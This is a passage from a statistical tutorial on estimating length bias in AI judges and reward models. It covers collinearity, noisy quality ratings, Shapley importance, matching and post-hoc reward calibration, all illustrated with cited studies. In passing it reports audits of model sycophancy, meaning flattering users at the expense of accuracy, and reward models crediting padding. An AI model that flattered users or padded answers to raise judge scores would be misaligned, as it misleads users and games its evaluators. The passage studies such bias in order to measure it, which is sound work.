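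The average scores don't show the strong preference for length that this result suggests on its own. The Sonnet sheets were about 2.3 times as long as the Luna sheets, at roughly 520 and 230 characters per answer, but they averaged 0.875 and the Luna sheets 0.868, on a scale where 1 is full marks. Scores among the Luna sheets ranged from 0.790 to 0.934, even though those sheets were all about the same length.

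According to Lin, an answer that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better, so among answers to the same question, length is a proxy for completeness. Writers also differ in how many words they use to make a point, and the judges do not give higher scores for the extra words. Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, or Simpson's paradox, in which an association disappears or reverses when we group the data differently.

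A small invented example shows how this works. A concise writer uses 100 characters per point and a wordy writer uses 200. Each writes three answers, making one, two and three points, and the judge gives one mark per point:

| Writer | Lengths (characters) | Marks | Average length | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 100, 200, 300 | 1, 2, 3 | 200 | 2 |
| Wordy | 200, 400, 600 | 1, 2, 3 | 400 | 2 |

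Length and marks have a correlation of 0.75 across the six answers, yet the wordy writer earns no extra marks for writing twice as much. Adding a separate intercept for each writer would not fix the regression, because length and marks correlate perfectly within each writer's answers. A regression that includes the number of points each answer makes would correctly give length a coefficient of zero.

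Lin's data support this explanation, but not conclusively. The data cover only six answer sheets from two families of models, so the comparison of long and short sheets is also a comparison of Sonnet with Luna. If the judges gave long answers an extra 0.03 and Sonnet's answers deserved 0.03 less, the averages would look much the same. Many answers also scored close to full marks, which left little room for a length bonus, and no human marker checked the scores.

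The two findings also fit together less easily than in the invented example, where the writers' lengths overlap. If all three Sonnet answers to a question were longer than all three Luna answers, and the two families had the same average rank on score, the rank correlation between length and score for those six answers could be at most 0.48. Medians of 0.60 or more therefore mean that, for at least half of the questions with a correlation, either the lengths overlapped or the longer family ranked higher. In the second case, Sonnet's leads must have been small or offset by losses on other questions, because the averages were so close. A breakdown by question would show which of these happened.

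The judges in this study also had a rubric for most questions and an official answer for 16 of the 24. A reward model has to judge completeness without either, so it might still use length as a substitute.

### A correlation that changes sign

Length and score can also correlate positively for one kind of prompt and negatively for another. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. The prompts fell into seven categories, including false claims backed by supposed expertise ("Authority Pressure") and demands for praise ("Egotistical Validation"). An AI judge rated each response from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most sycophantic.

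In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer responses had somewhat higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of +0.178. Within categories the figure varied widely:

| Responses compared | Correlation of length and sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| All categories together | +0.178 |
| Authority Pressure | +0.548 |
| Unethical Proposals | +0.510 |
| Egotistical Validation | −0.163 |

Keough considers two explanations without choosing between them. The judge may give longer responses higher scores, or longer responses may contain more flattery, because praise takes words. But Keough argues that the negative correlation counts against a pure length effect, since a judge influenced only by length would produce a positive correlation everywhere. In Egotistical Validation, the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive.

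This argument rules out length as the only influence on the scores, but it does not rule out a constant length bias. Suppose the judge's score is 0.2 × length + 0.9 × flattery, plus noise, with all variables standardized. If flattery and length correlate at +0.4 in one category and −0.4 in another, the score will correlate with length at 0.2 + 0.36 = +0.56 in the first and 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16 in the second. A judge with no length bias would produce nearly the same figures if flattery and length correlated at +0.6 in the first category and −0.18 in the second. The change of sign shows that either the relationship between length and content differs between categories or length affects the judge's score differently.

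A reversal like this is plausible because agreeing with someone can take fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for model and post. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on the poster, the verdict had no reliable association with response length. So even the association between length and sycophancy depends on how researchers measure sycophancy.

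The negative correlation in Keough's audit is also uncertain. If the seven categories were about equally common in the sample, Egotistical Validation had around 170 responses, and a 95% interval for its correlation would run from about −0.31 to −0.01. An interval that accounted for the same prompts recurring across models and conditions would probably be wider.

The system instructions could also have contributed to the correlations. Keough tested each prompt with no extra instruction, with a direct instruction to put truth before agreement, and with an instruction to write out a check of the user's claims before answering. Both instructions reduced sycophancy, and the written check adds text to the response. Comparing responses under the same instruction would remove this common cause, but it wouldn't show whether the judge was responding to the length or to the flattery. Keough suggests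 that settling this would take a study designed to hold length fixed.

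## Length, detail and helpfulness in one regression: collinearity and measurement error

Even with the right causal diagram, an analyst has to estimate effects from answers in which length, detail and helpfulness tend to rise together. This correlation between predictors, called collinearity, only makes the estimates less certain, though people often blame it when the estimates look wrong. Errors in measuring quality or detail bias the estimates, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

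### What collinearity does

The first section showed that the coefficient on an attribute depends only on the part of the attribute that length does not predict. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which holds exactly for any least-squares regression. If detail and length have a correlation of 0.6, length predicts 36% of the variance in detail, and the regression estimates the coefficient on detail from the other 64%. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% remains.

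The variance inflation factor measures the cost:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between detail and length. With more predictors, r² becomes the share of the variance in detail that all the other predictors explain together. The factor is the ratio of the coefficient's variance to what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated, so the margin of error grows with its square root. The margins below are for 1,000 answers, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of one and an error term with a standard deviation of 0.8.

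| Correlation of detail and length | Variance in detail left to use | VIF | 95% margin for the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | ±0.05 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.56 | ±0.06 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.26 | ±0.11 |

If the score is a linear function of detail and length, the estimates center on the true values in every row. At a correlation of 0.9, the estimates are more spread out, and about five times as many answers would bring the margin back to ±0.05.

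When the estimated coefficient for detail is too high, the estimate for length is also usually too low. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum of the two coefficients has a margin of error of only ±0.05, although each one alone has a margin of ±0.11. A regression on a thousand answers can therefore estimate quite precisely how much the score rises when detail and length both increase, but not how much of the rise to attribute to each.

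Dropping length from the regression narrows the margin of error on the coefficient for detail, but it also changes what that coefficient estimates. The variance inflation factor (VIF) is the same whether length is a confounder or a mediator, so researchers can't use it to decide whether to control for length.

High collinearity makes other mistakes more harmful. When length and detail correlate at 0.9, the coefficient on detail depends heavily on unusual answers, such as terse ones packed with facts and long ones with little information. If the terse answers mostly come from one model that the judge scores higher for other reasons, or if the effect of length levels off in long answers, the coefficient on detail can be badly wrong.

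### A noisy measure of quality

Software can count words exactly, but someone has to rate quality, and ratings contain errors. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between answers.

Suppose a judge's score depends only on quality, R = 0.7Q + noise, and quality correlates 0.6 with length. All variables have a standard deviation of one. With a perfect measure of quality in the regression, length would get a coefficient of zero. But suppose the analyst has only a quality rating with a reliability of 0.7, whose errors are random. This rating correlates √0.7, or about 0.84, with true quality, so it correlates 0.84 × 0.6 = 0.50 with length and 0.84 × 0.7 = 0.59 with the score. Length correlates 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with the score, and its coefficient is

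(0.42 − 0.50 × 0.59) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.17.

The rating misses some real differences in quality, and length predicts part of what it misses. An analyst who reported that "the judge rewards length even after controlling for quality" would therefore be wrong. The false coefficient on length would be 0.06 if the rating's reliability were 0.9, and 0.26 if it were 0.5. A noisy rating of detail produces the same error.

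Ratings this noisy are common. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings of 21,362 answers on five attributes, collected to train reward models. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence. These figures are a rough guide to the reliability of a single rating. They come from the final data, after the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of all annotations. In the initial collection, agreement on helpfulness was 0.47. By a standard formula, averaging three raters' scores would raise a reliability of 0.55 to about 0.78.

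*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the association. Westfall and Yarkoni then ran 10,000 simulations of 120 days each, in which the only control was people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4. Ice cream sales still had a statistically significant association with deaths in 92% of the simulations.

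Larger samples make such false findings more common, because the margin of error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 for both predictors, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 25% of the time. Many collections of scored answers have about 30,000 observations.

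They also found that false positives are most common at moderate reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this result to the assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. When the predictor under study has no measurement error, as with a word count, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false association, so a terrible quality rating would be a worse control than a mediocre one. Zoh and colleagues add that researchers use the same statistical test whether the control is a confounder or a mediator, so the problem arises in both cases.

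An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for it. In the example, dividing the rating's correlations by √0.7 gives back 0.6 and 0.7, and the coefficient on length becomes zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can build in this correction. If the reliability is unknown, the analyst can calculate how low it would have to be for noise to explain the whole coefficient on length:

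corr(rating, L) × corr(rating, R) / corr(L, R).

In the example, this is 0.50 × 0.59 / 0.42 = 0.70. If the result were 0.3 and the raters agreed well, random noise would be a poor explanation for a positive length coefficient.

### Raters who infer quality from length

These corrections assume that the errors in the ratings have nothing to do with length. But raters may take a long answer for a good one. Suppose the rating equals Q + hL, where h is the undeserved credit that raters give for length, and the judge's score is 0.7Q + cL. Replacing Q with the rating minus hL gives

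R = 0.7 × rating + (c − 0.7h) × L.

The coefficient on length is now the judge's reward for length minus a share of the raters' reward for length. Suppose h is 0.2. If the judge ignores length, the coefficient is −0.14 and the judge appears to penalise long answers. If the judge rewards length with c = 0.14, the coefficient is zero and the judge appears unbiased. High agreement between raters does not rule out this bias, because raters who all overrate long answers will agree with one another.

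In these examples, random noise in the ratings therefore raises the length coefficient, while undeserved credit for length lowers it. With the noise from the earlier example, the two errors would cancel if h were about 0.4. A length coefficient near zero after controlling for human ratings could mean that the judge has no length bias or that two errors offset each other.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

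Chen and colleagues' regression of 29,347 ratings, introduced in the first section, shows how hard it is to interpret a length coefficient in real data. The ratings come from PRISM, a public data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words.

The regression gives each conversation, model and screen position its own intercept. The length coefficient therefore reflects whether an answer gets a higher rating when it is long relative to the other answers in its conversation and to its model's usual answers. The table shows the change in rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

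| Feature | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of word count | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | Phrases such as "as an AI" (log count) | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | List, heading and bold lines (log count) | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of truncation, repetition and invented dialogue | 1.58 |
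| Personal fit | Similarity to the rater's self-description | 0.83 |
| Viewpoints | Phrases such as "others argue" (log count) | 0.65 |
| Information density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a rule-based tool | 0.19 |
| Validation | Phrases such as "great question" (log count) | 0.09 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Caution | Phrases such as "be careful" (log count) | 0.05 |

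The standard error for length is 0.31, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 5.56 points. But a model's knowledge of the subject could be a confounder, as with Arena's style control. If so, padding would raise the score by less than 5.56 points. Completeness, which the regression does not measure, could be a mediator. In that case, the 5.56 points would include some reward that longer answers deserve for being more complete.

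The coefficients on the other features also have two readings, depending on whether length is a confounder or a mediator of the feature's effect.

| Result | If length is a confounder | If length is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, 3.69 | Long answers happen to match the prompt more closely, and the control removes the reward for length. | Covering more of the question takes words, so the total effect is larger than 3.69. |
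| Refusals, −2.14 | Long answers have more room for disclaimers, which would look less harmful without the control. | Refusing makes an answer shorter, so the total cost is more than 2.14 points. |
| Lists, 1.93 | Something else makes answers long and full of lists, and 1.93 is closer to the effect of lists. | Lists add words, and 1.93 leaves out what those words earned. |
| Coherence, 1.58 | Long answers hit the length limit and break off, which would hide some of the value of coherence. | Repetition and invented dialogue add words, so part of their cost is offset by a reward for length. |

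Both readings of the coherence result could be right, since the length limit cut off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence, 1.8% were repetitive and 1.3% continued into invented dialogue. Truncation also affects the length coefficient. It results from writing too much, so controlling for it removes a real penalty for long answers.

Features with coefficients near zero may still affect the rating through length. Cautious phrases, for example, have almost no association with the rating after controlling for length, but their total effect could still be positive if they make answers longer.

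In later turns, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, and the length coefficient was only 1.84 points. Confounding could explain the drop. A model's intercept accounts for its average quality but not for its better knowledge of certain subjects, whereas two answers from one model to one prompt draw on the same knowledge. Mediation could also explain it, because two such answers probably differ less in how much they cover, so the longer one has less extra content to reward. However, the coefficients on relevance, refusals and coherence also shrank, to between 30% and 53% of their earlier size. The length coefficient fell to 33%, so much of its drop may come from something that affected all the features, such as the greater similarity between two answers from one model.

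Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with this perception, at 0.09 standard deviations per standard deviation of length, while the density of numbers and names had almost none. The association with length was 0.16 when Chen and colleagues used the length of the chosen answer rather than its difference in length from the alternatives.

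Using perceived factuality as a control for quality could mislead in two ways. If longer answers contained more facts, perceived factuality is a mediator, and the control would remove credit those answers deserved. If raters merely assumed that longer answers contained more facts, length bias works through that perception, and the control would hide the bias. The length coefficient would probably fall in both cases. Independent fact-checking could distinguish them, but Chen and colleagues had none.

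Other results suggest that participants often did want more content. The coefficient on length was 1.38 points higher for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The text-matching method used to find these requests missed most of them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. These results don't rule out a length bias, because a reader can want more content and still mistake padding for it.

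The weight on length also varied between participants. When each participant's ratings are scaled to a standard deviation of one, the weights have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things equal.

### Counts that rise with length

Several features in the PRISM regression are counts, which tend to rise with length even when the writing style stays the same. Suppose answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and exclamation marks occur at random, once per 100 words on average. The number of exclamation marks then correlates 0.5 with length. Commas, if they occur at random five times per 100 words on average, correlate 0.79 with length. If length correlates 0.4 with the score and punctuation does not affect the score, exclamation marks will still correlate 0.2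 with the score and commas 0.32.

Controlling for length brings both coefficients to zero, which is the correct result. Length is a confounder here because longer answers have more places for punctuation, while adding an exclamation mark doesn't change the word count.

List items are made of words, so an answer with five extra items of 12 words each is 60 words longer unless the writer cuts something. When the regression includes length, the coefficient on the number of items therefore describes replacing other text with list items, as with the caveats in the first section. Dividing the number of items by length gives a rate, whose coefficient has a different meaning.

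### Ratings that overlap

Ratings of detail, verbosity and helpfulness can overlap so much that holding one fixed while changing another makes little sense. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, and describes a reward model built from understandable parts. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 questions, such as whether it gives enough detail and whether it is too long. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with the answer's length in tokens to predict which of two answers people preferred.

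Go and colleagues used two language models as raters, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Flan-T5-XL. These are some of the coefficients for human preferences about helpfulness in the HH-RLHF data set:

| Feature (higher is better, except length) | Rated by GPT-3.5 | Rated by Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
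| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |

The coefficient on length describes the difference in score when an answer has more tokens but is no more detailed, no more helpful and no closer to being too long. Adding a real paragraph would usually change all of these, so its effect combines several coefficients. The positive coefficient on length also doesn't show that people rewarded padding, because the detail ratings are noisy and length may reflect detail that the ratings missed.

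Go and colleagues found that the ratings mostly correlate positively with one another. The coefficient on helpfulness is large with one rater and close to zero with the other, and the coefficient on readability changes sign. Some of this reflects real differences between the raters. But the regression also penalizes large coefficients, which affects how it divides an effect among correlated ratings.

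The overlap did little harm to the predictions. Go and colleagues used the Flan-T5 version to pick the best of 16 answers and had another model compare each pick with a random answer from the same set. The picks won 75.4% of the time when the regression used six features and 74.2% when it used all 14, a difference within the margin of error. A regression can therefore be a good reward model even if its individual coefficients are hard to interpret.

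For *HelpSteer*, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected human ratings for 37,120 answers. They defined verbosity as the amount of detail in an answer, so it measures content as much as length. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness. In a regression, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and each was statistically significant.

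However, they defined correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so with correctness held fixed, the coefficient on verbosity leaves out much of what detail contributes by adding such facts. Each answer also had only one annotator, so a good overall impression could have raised all the ratings together. The usual corrections for measurement error assume random noise, and such shared errors violate that assumption.

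In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell to 0.06, and Wang and colleagues concluded that verbosity had less influence on the annotators. But the prompts and models had also changed since HelpSteer, and the average answer had grown from 497 to 1,493 characters. The correlation may have fallen because extra detail was less useful in answers that were already long.

They also argue that a reward model trained to predict verbosity separately can distinguish it from overall quality. A developer can then decide how much weight to give verbosity. But the model still learns its helpfulness score from people's helpfulness ratings, so any undeserved credit the raters gave for length can remain in the helpfulness score.

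### Dividing up the explained variance

In the HelpSteer ratings, correctness correlates 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness. Adding the other three ratings explains only about 0.3 percentage points more. Verbosity alone would explain 6.5%, but correctness already accounts for nearly all of that.

Commonality analysis measures the overlap among predictors by fitting the regression with every combination of them and dividing the explained variance into unique and shared parts. A predictor's unique part is how much the explained variance falls when the analyst removes that predictor from the full regression.

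The PRISM results allow such a division between two groups of features. One group has the seven features that Chen and colleagues designed to match qualities in a survey, such as relevance and coherence. The other has length, lists, sentiment, validation and refusals.

| Included in the regression | Variance explained within conversations |
|---|---|
| Model and position only | 19.5% |
| With the seven survey-matched features | 22.6% |
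| With length and the other four features | 23.1% |
| With all twelve features | 25.6% |

The seven features uniquely explain 25.6 − 23.1 = 2.5%, and length's group uniquely explains 25.6 − 22.6 = 3.0%. The remaining 0.6% of the 6.1% that the features add is shared. The 3.0% may still be related to quality, because "unique" means only that the other measured features do not explain it, and completeness was not among them. The intercepts for models went in first, so the 19.5% includes anything they share with length.

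Shapley analysis also divides the shared part. It adds the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one increases the explained variance. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces this idea in regression to Lindeman and colleagues in 1980, and *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives its usual name, LMG. With two predictors or groups, each gets half of the shared part, so in PRISM the seven features get 2.8% and length's group gets 3.3%.

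The shares add up, but splitting the overlap this way is a convention. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) compares LMG with another rule, the proportionate value, which can divide the same explained variance differently. The shares also depend on which predictors the analyst includes. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives an extreme case in which only one predictor affects the outcome but several others are perfectly correlated with that predictor. Each gets an equal share, so the share of the predictor that affects the outcome approaches zero as the number of correlated predictors grows.

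This can easily happen with length, which an analyst might enter as both words and tokens. In the previous section's example, where detail and length each correlate 0.5 with the score and 0.6 with each other, each gets 15.6% of the variance. Adding a second, identical measure of length reduces detail's share to 12.5% and raises length's combined share to 18.8%, although it adds no information.

Reward models that combine text with separate features raise a similar question about the order in which features are added. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, started with a model that used only the text and scored 0.74 at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding one feature at a time raised the score to 0.77 with length, 0.80 with toxicity, 0.76 with refusals and 0.79 with similarity to the prompt. These gains sum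 to 0.16, but adding all four features together raised the score by only 0.10, which suggests that the features overlap. The text-only model can also pick up some information about length, so the gain of 0.03 does not measure length's whole contribution.

Neither commonality nor Shapley analysis uses the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram. In the example with equal shares, length gets 15.6% under all three causal stories from the previous section, including the one in which the judge ignores length.

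## Alternative specifications and what each one assumes

Besides adding a single linear term for length, an analyst can use a nonlinear term, compare answers of similar length, subtract a fitted length curve from the scores, or deduct a fixed amount per character. These methods address different questions, and each can fail in a different way.

### Reporting both estimates

The simplest alternative is to fit the regression without length and then with it, and report the attribute's coefficient from each, b₁ and b₂. If nothing unmeasured distorts the regressions, readers who think length is a mediator can take b₁ as the attribute's total effect, and readers who think it is a confounder can take b₂ instead. If the two coefficients are close, the choice between them hardly matters.

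The true effect can lie outside the range between the two estimates, though. Suppose every variable has a standard deviation of one, and quality correlates 0.5 with detail, 0.5 with length and 0.6 with the score. If detail, length and the score are connected only through quality, detail has no effect on the score, but b₁ is 0.30 and b₂ is 0.24. An analyst might report that the effect of detail is robust to controlling for length, when both estimates come from quality, which neither regression includes.

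### The shape of the length term

With the term c·L, an extra word changes the predicted reward by the same amount in a 900-word answer as in a 50-word one. With c·log L, each doubling of length changes it by the same amount. Chen and colleagues used this form for the PRISM ratings. For pairs of answers, Arena's style control divides the difference in length by the combined length. With a saturating form, such as the tanh in length-controlled AlpacaEval, the effect of a length difference levels off as the difference grows.

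| Lengths compared (words) | Difference | Doublings | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 500 and 600 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 500 and 1,000 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 100 and 1,600 | 1,500 | 4.00 | 0.88 |

The relative difference equals tanh(½ ln(L₁/L₂)), so it is roughly proportional to the log ratio when two answers have similar lengths and levels off near 1 in absolute value when their lengths are very different.

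Assuming the wrong shape for the relationship between length and score can create a false effect for any attribute that is common at particular lengths. Suppose each doubling of length adds one point, tables add nothing, and a data set has answers of 100, 200 and 400 words. All of the 400-word answers have tables, and none of the others do. A regression with a straight line for length estimates from the shorter answers that each extra 100 words adds one point. It therefore predicts that the 400-word answers will score two points more than the 200-word ones. They score only one point more, so tables get a coefficient of −1.

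A separate intercept for each band of lengths, or a smooth curve, avoids this error if each length includes answers with and without tables. But a better shape only makes the adjustment for length more complete, which can remove more of the effect the analyst wanted to measure if length is a mediator.

### A separate length effect for each kind of prompt

An interaction lets the length coefficient vary with the type of prompt p:

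R = a_p + b·A + c_p·L + error.

Suppose a judge's scores rise by 0.5 points per 100 words on requests for explanations and fall by 0.3 points per 100 words on yes-or-no questions. If the two types are equally common and their answers vary equally in length, a regression with one length coefficient gives +0.1, and length appears to have little effect on scores. Adding an interaction between length and prompt type recovers both figures. It also keeps the error in the length term from biasing the coefficients of attributes that are more common in one type of prompt.

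Estimating a separate coefficient for each type of prompt reduces precision, because each estimate rests on fewer answers. The types also have to be defined from the prompts, because sorting by a feature of the answer, such as whether it contains code, may again condition on a consequence of the attribute. A larger coefficient for explanations does not necessarily mean a larger bias, since explanations can benefit more from an extra paragraph than other answers can.

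### Turning counts into densities

Eshuijs and colleagues counted cautious phrases per 100 words instead of per response. If N is the count, the regression becomes

R = a + b·(N/L) + c·L + error.

The coefficient b describes how the score changes with the density of an attribute, but dividing by length does not remove the effect of length. One disclaimer in a 50-word answer is a density of 2 per 100 words, and one in a 500-word answer is a density of 0.2. If every answer has one disclaimer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, a regression on density alone will make disclaimers appear to lower the score. The regression therefore still needs a separate length term with a suitable functional form.

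Density and count rank answers of the same length identically, so b still describes replacing other text with the attribute. The two measures differ across lengths, because one more disclaimer raises the density ten times as much in a 50-word answer as in a 500-word answer. Density is appropriate if the judge responds to the overall tone, but not if it deducts a fixed amount per disclaimer. Padding an answer also lowers its density, so a developer who penalizes a high density of disclaimers may get longer answers with just as many disclaimers.

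### Excess length or excess quality

An analyst who has a quality rating can split the overlap between quality and length in either order. Excess length is what remains of length after a regression on quality, and excess quality is what remains of quality after a regression on length. The two specifications are

R = a + b·Q + c·(excess length) + error

R = a + b·(excess quality) + c·L + error.

In an invented example, quality, length and the score each have a standard deviation of one. The correlation is 0.5 between quality and length, 0.6 between quality and the score, and 0.5 between length and the score.

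| Predictors | Coefficient on quality | Coefficient on length | Variance credited to quality | Variance credited to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and length | 0.47 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Quality and excess length | 0.60 | 0.27 | 36.0% | 5.3% |
| Excess quality and length | 0.47 | 0.50 | 16.3% | 25.0% |

All three regressions make the same predictions and explain 41.3% of the variance in reward scores. Using excess length assigns the 19.7 percentage points that quality and length share to quality, which makes sense if better answers are longer because they say more. Using excess quality assigns those points to length, which makes sense if a length target came first and limited how much the writer could cover.

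Length-adjusted scores involve the same choice. Subtracting 0.5 × length from each score removes everything that length predicts, and reduces the average score difference for an answer one standard deviation better from 0.60 to 0.35. Subtracting 0.27 × excess length leaves this difference at 0.60.

The figure of 0.35, which matches neither coefficient on quality in the table, comes from first adjusting the scores for length and then regressing the adjusted scores on the original quality rating. This two-step shortcut removes length from the score but not from the quality rating, so it understates even the coefficient of 0.47 from the ordinary regression. It also understates the coefficient on any other attribute that correlates with length.

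All of these figures assume that the quality rating is accurate. If the rating is noisy, excess length will still partly reflect quality, and penalizing it will penalize good answers.

### Matching on length

Matching replaces the length term with a direct comparison. For each answer that has the attribute, the analyst looks for an answer to the same prompt that lacks it and is within, say, 10% of the same length. The estimate is

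average of [R(with the attribute) − R(without it)] over the matched pairs.

Matching answers on length doesn't require assuming that reward follows a straight line or a particular curve, and unmatched answers show where the data have gaps. However, dropping those answers changes the question. If a table usually adds 150 words, the matched tables will tend to be small or to appear in answers where the writer cut something else, so the estimate describes unusually compact tables.

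Length is a bad control when the attribute itself adds words. In that case, matching on the prompt, the model and any instruction about length is safer.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

A developer may want corrected scores and not just an estimate of one attribute's effect. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that needs no retraining of the reward model. They assume that each reward is a sum of two parts,

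r(x) = r*(x) + b(L),

where r* is the reward that answer x deserves and b(L) is a bonus that depends only on its length in characters.

They estimate the bonus by local regression. For each length, the method takes a fixed share of the answers closest to that length, gives the closest ones the most weight and fits a straight line. It then repeats the fit, with less weight on answers whose rewards lie far from the fitted values. Joining the results gives a curve r̂(L), and the corrected difference between two answers is

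[r(x₁) − r(x₂)] − [r̂(L₁) − r̂(L₂)].

Huang and colleagues tested this with 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the model must pick the better one. The average score rose by 3.11 points, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.02 to +9.22. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character instead raised the average by 2.18 points. The method they tested corrected the rewards for 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

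The correction needs enough answers at every length and a length bonus that changes gradually. A more demanding assumption is that answers of any two lengths deserve the same reward on average. If 300-word answers deserve one point more than 100-word answers and the reward model gives them exactly that, the correction removes the point.

The gains on RewardBench show that, for most of these models, what the correction removed was more misleading than useful on that benchmark. This may not hold where longer answers tend to be more complete. A single curve also ignores differences between prompts, which is the weakness Lamparth and colleagues found when they tested such a correction.

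### How strong would unmeasured quality have to be?

Sensitivity analysis leaves the regression as it is and asks how much an omitted variable could have changed the result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) give a formula for this in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*. For a regression of the score on an attribute and length that leaves out quality, it is

size of the bias = SE × √df × √[S × T / (1 − T)].

SE is the standard error of the attribute's coefficient, and df is the number of answers minus the number of coefficients. Quality would explain a share S of the variance in the score that the attribute and length leave unexplained, and a share T of the variance in the attribute that length leaves unexplained.

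Suppose a regression on 1,000 answers estimates the attribute's coefficient at 0.15, with a standard error of 0.03. If quality explained 10% of the remaining variance in the score and 5% in the attribute, the bias would be 0.07, and the true coefficient would be either 0.08 or 0.22, depending on the direction of the bias. At 30% and 10%, the bias would be 0.17, enough to account for the whole estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett also define a robustness value, which is 14.6% in this example. An omitted variable that explained less than 14.6% of the remaining variance in both the score and the attribute could not reduce the coefficient to zero.

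T is easy to misjudge because it describes answers of the same length. In the earlier example where length was a collider, quality explained 11.1% of the variance in caveats among such answers, and 27.3% of the remaining variance in the score. With these values, the formula gives a bias of 0.2, exactly the size of the false effect of caveats. An analyst might instead set T to zero, because caveats and quality were unrelated overall, and find no bias.

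An analyst can get plausible values for S and T by having experts rate a sample of the answers. The calculation covers only omitted variables, so it can't be used to decide whether the regression should include length. It also assumes that the length term has the correct shape.

### Length credit beyond what people give

Another specification uses people as the standard. The outcome is the difference between the judge's score and the human score for the same answer:

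judge's score − human score = a + δ·L + error.

If δ is positive, the judge's scores rise faster with length than people's scores do. The regression doesn't require a separate measure of completeness, because any credit that people and the judge both give for completeness cancels out. Random errors in the human scores do less harm here than when the scores serve as a control, because they make δ less precise but don't bias it, as long as they are unrelated to length.

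Kishore (2026) demonstrates the method in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English. The simulated data represent 120 written requests to a professor for more time, which three human raters and three language models scored from 0 to 5. The difference between the models' average and the human average rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (9.5 words), with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.32.

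Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the models' scores. Given the variances in the tutorial, scores rose by about 0.38 points per standard deviation of length for the human raters and 0.61 for the models. Under the regression, more than half of the credit the models give for length therefore counts as legitimate. Kishore notes that a polite request often takes more words, for example to give reasons, so some credit for length is expected.

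Kishore had built a length bonus into the models' scores but not into the human ones. The usual checks missed it because the models' average correlated 0.88 with the human average and the two sets of scores had nearly the same mean. The example shows that the regression can detect such a bonus when the human scores are free of it, but it is not evidence about real judges.

With real data, δ is the judge's length credit minus the human raters' length credit, so it measures the judge's bias only if the raters are unbiased about length. If they reward length itself as much as the judge does, δ is zero and the judge looks unbiased. If they skim long answers and miss correct points, a judge that credits those points will look biased. *PRIMEAPE*'s comparison of judges with human choices depends on the same assumption.

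The two sets of scores also need the same scale. Suppose people's scores rise by 0.4 points per standard deviation of length, and a judge ranks every answer as they do but spreads its scores 25% more widely. Then δ is 0.1, even though the judge has no extra preference for length.

### A fixed price per character

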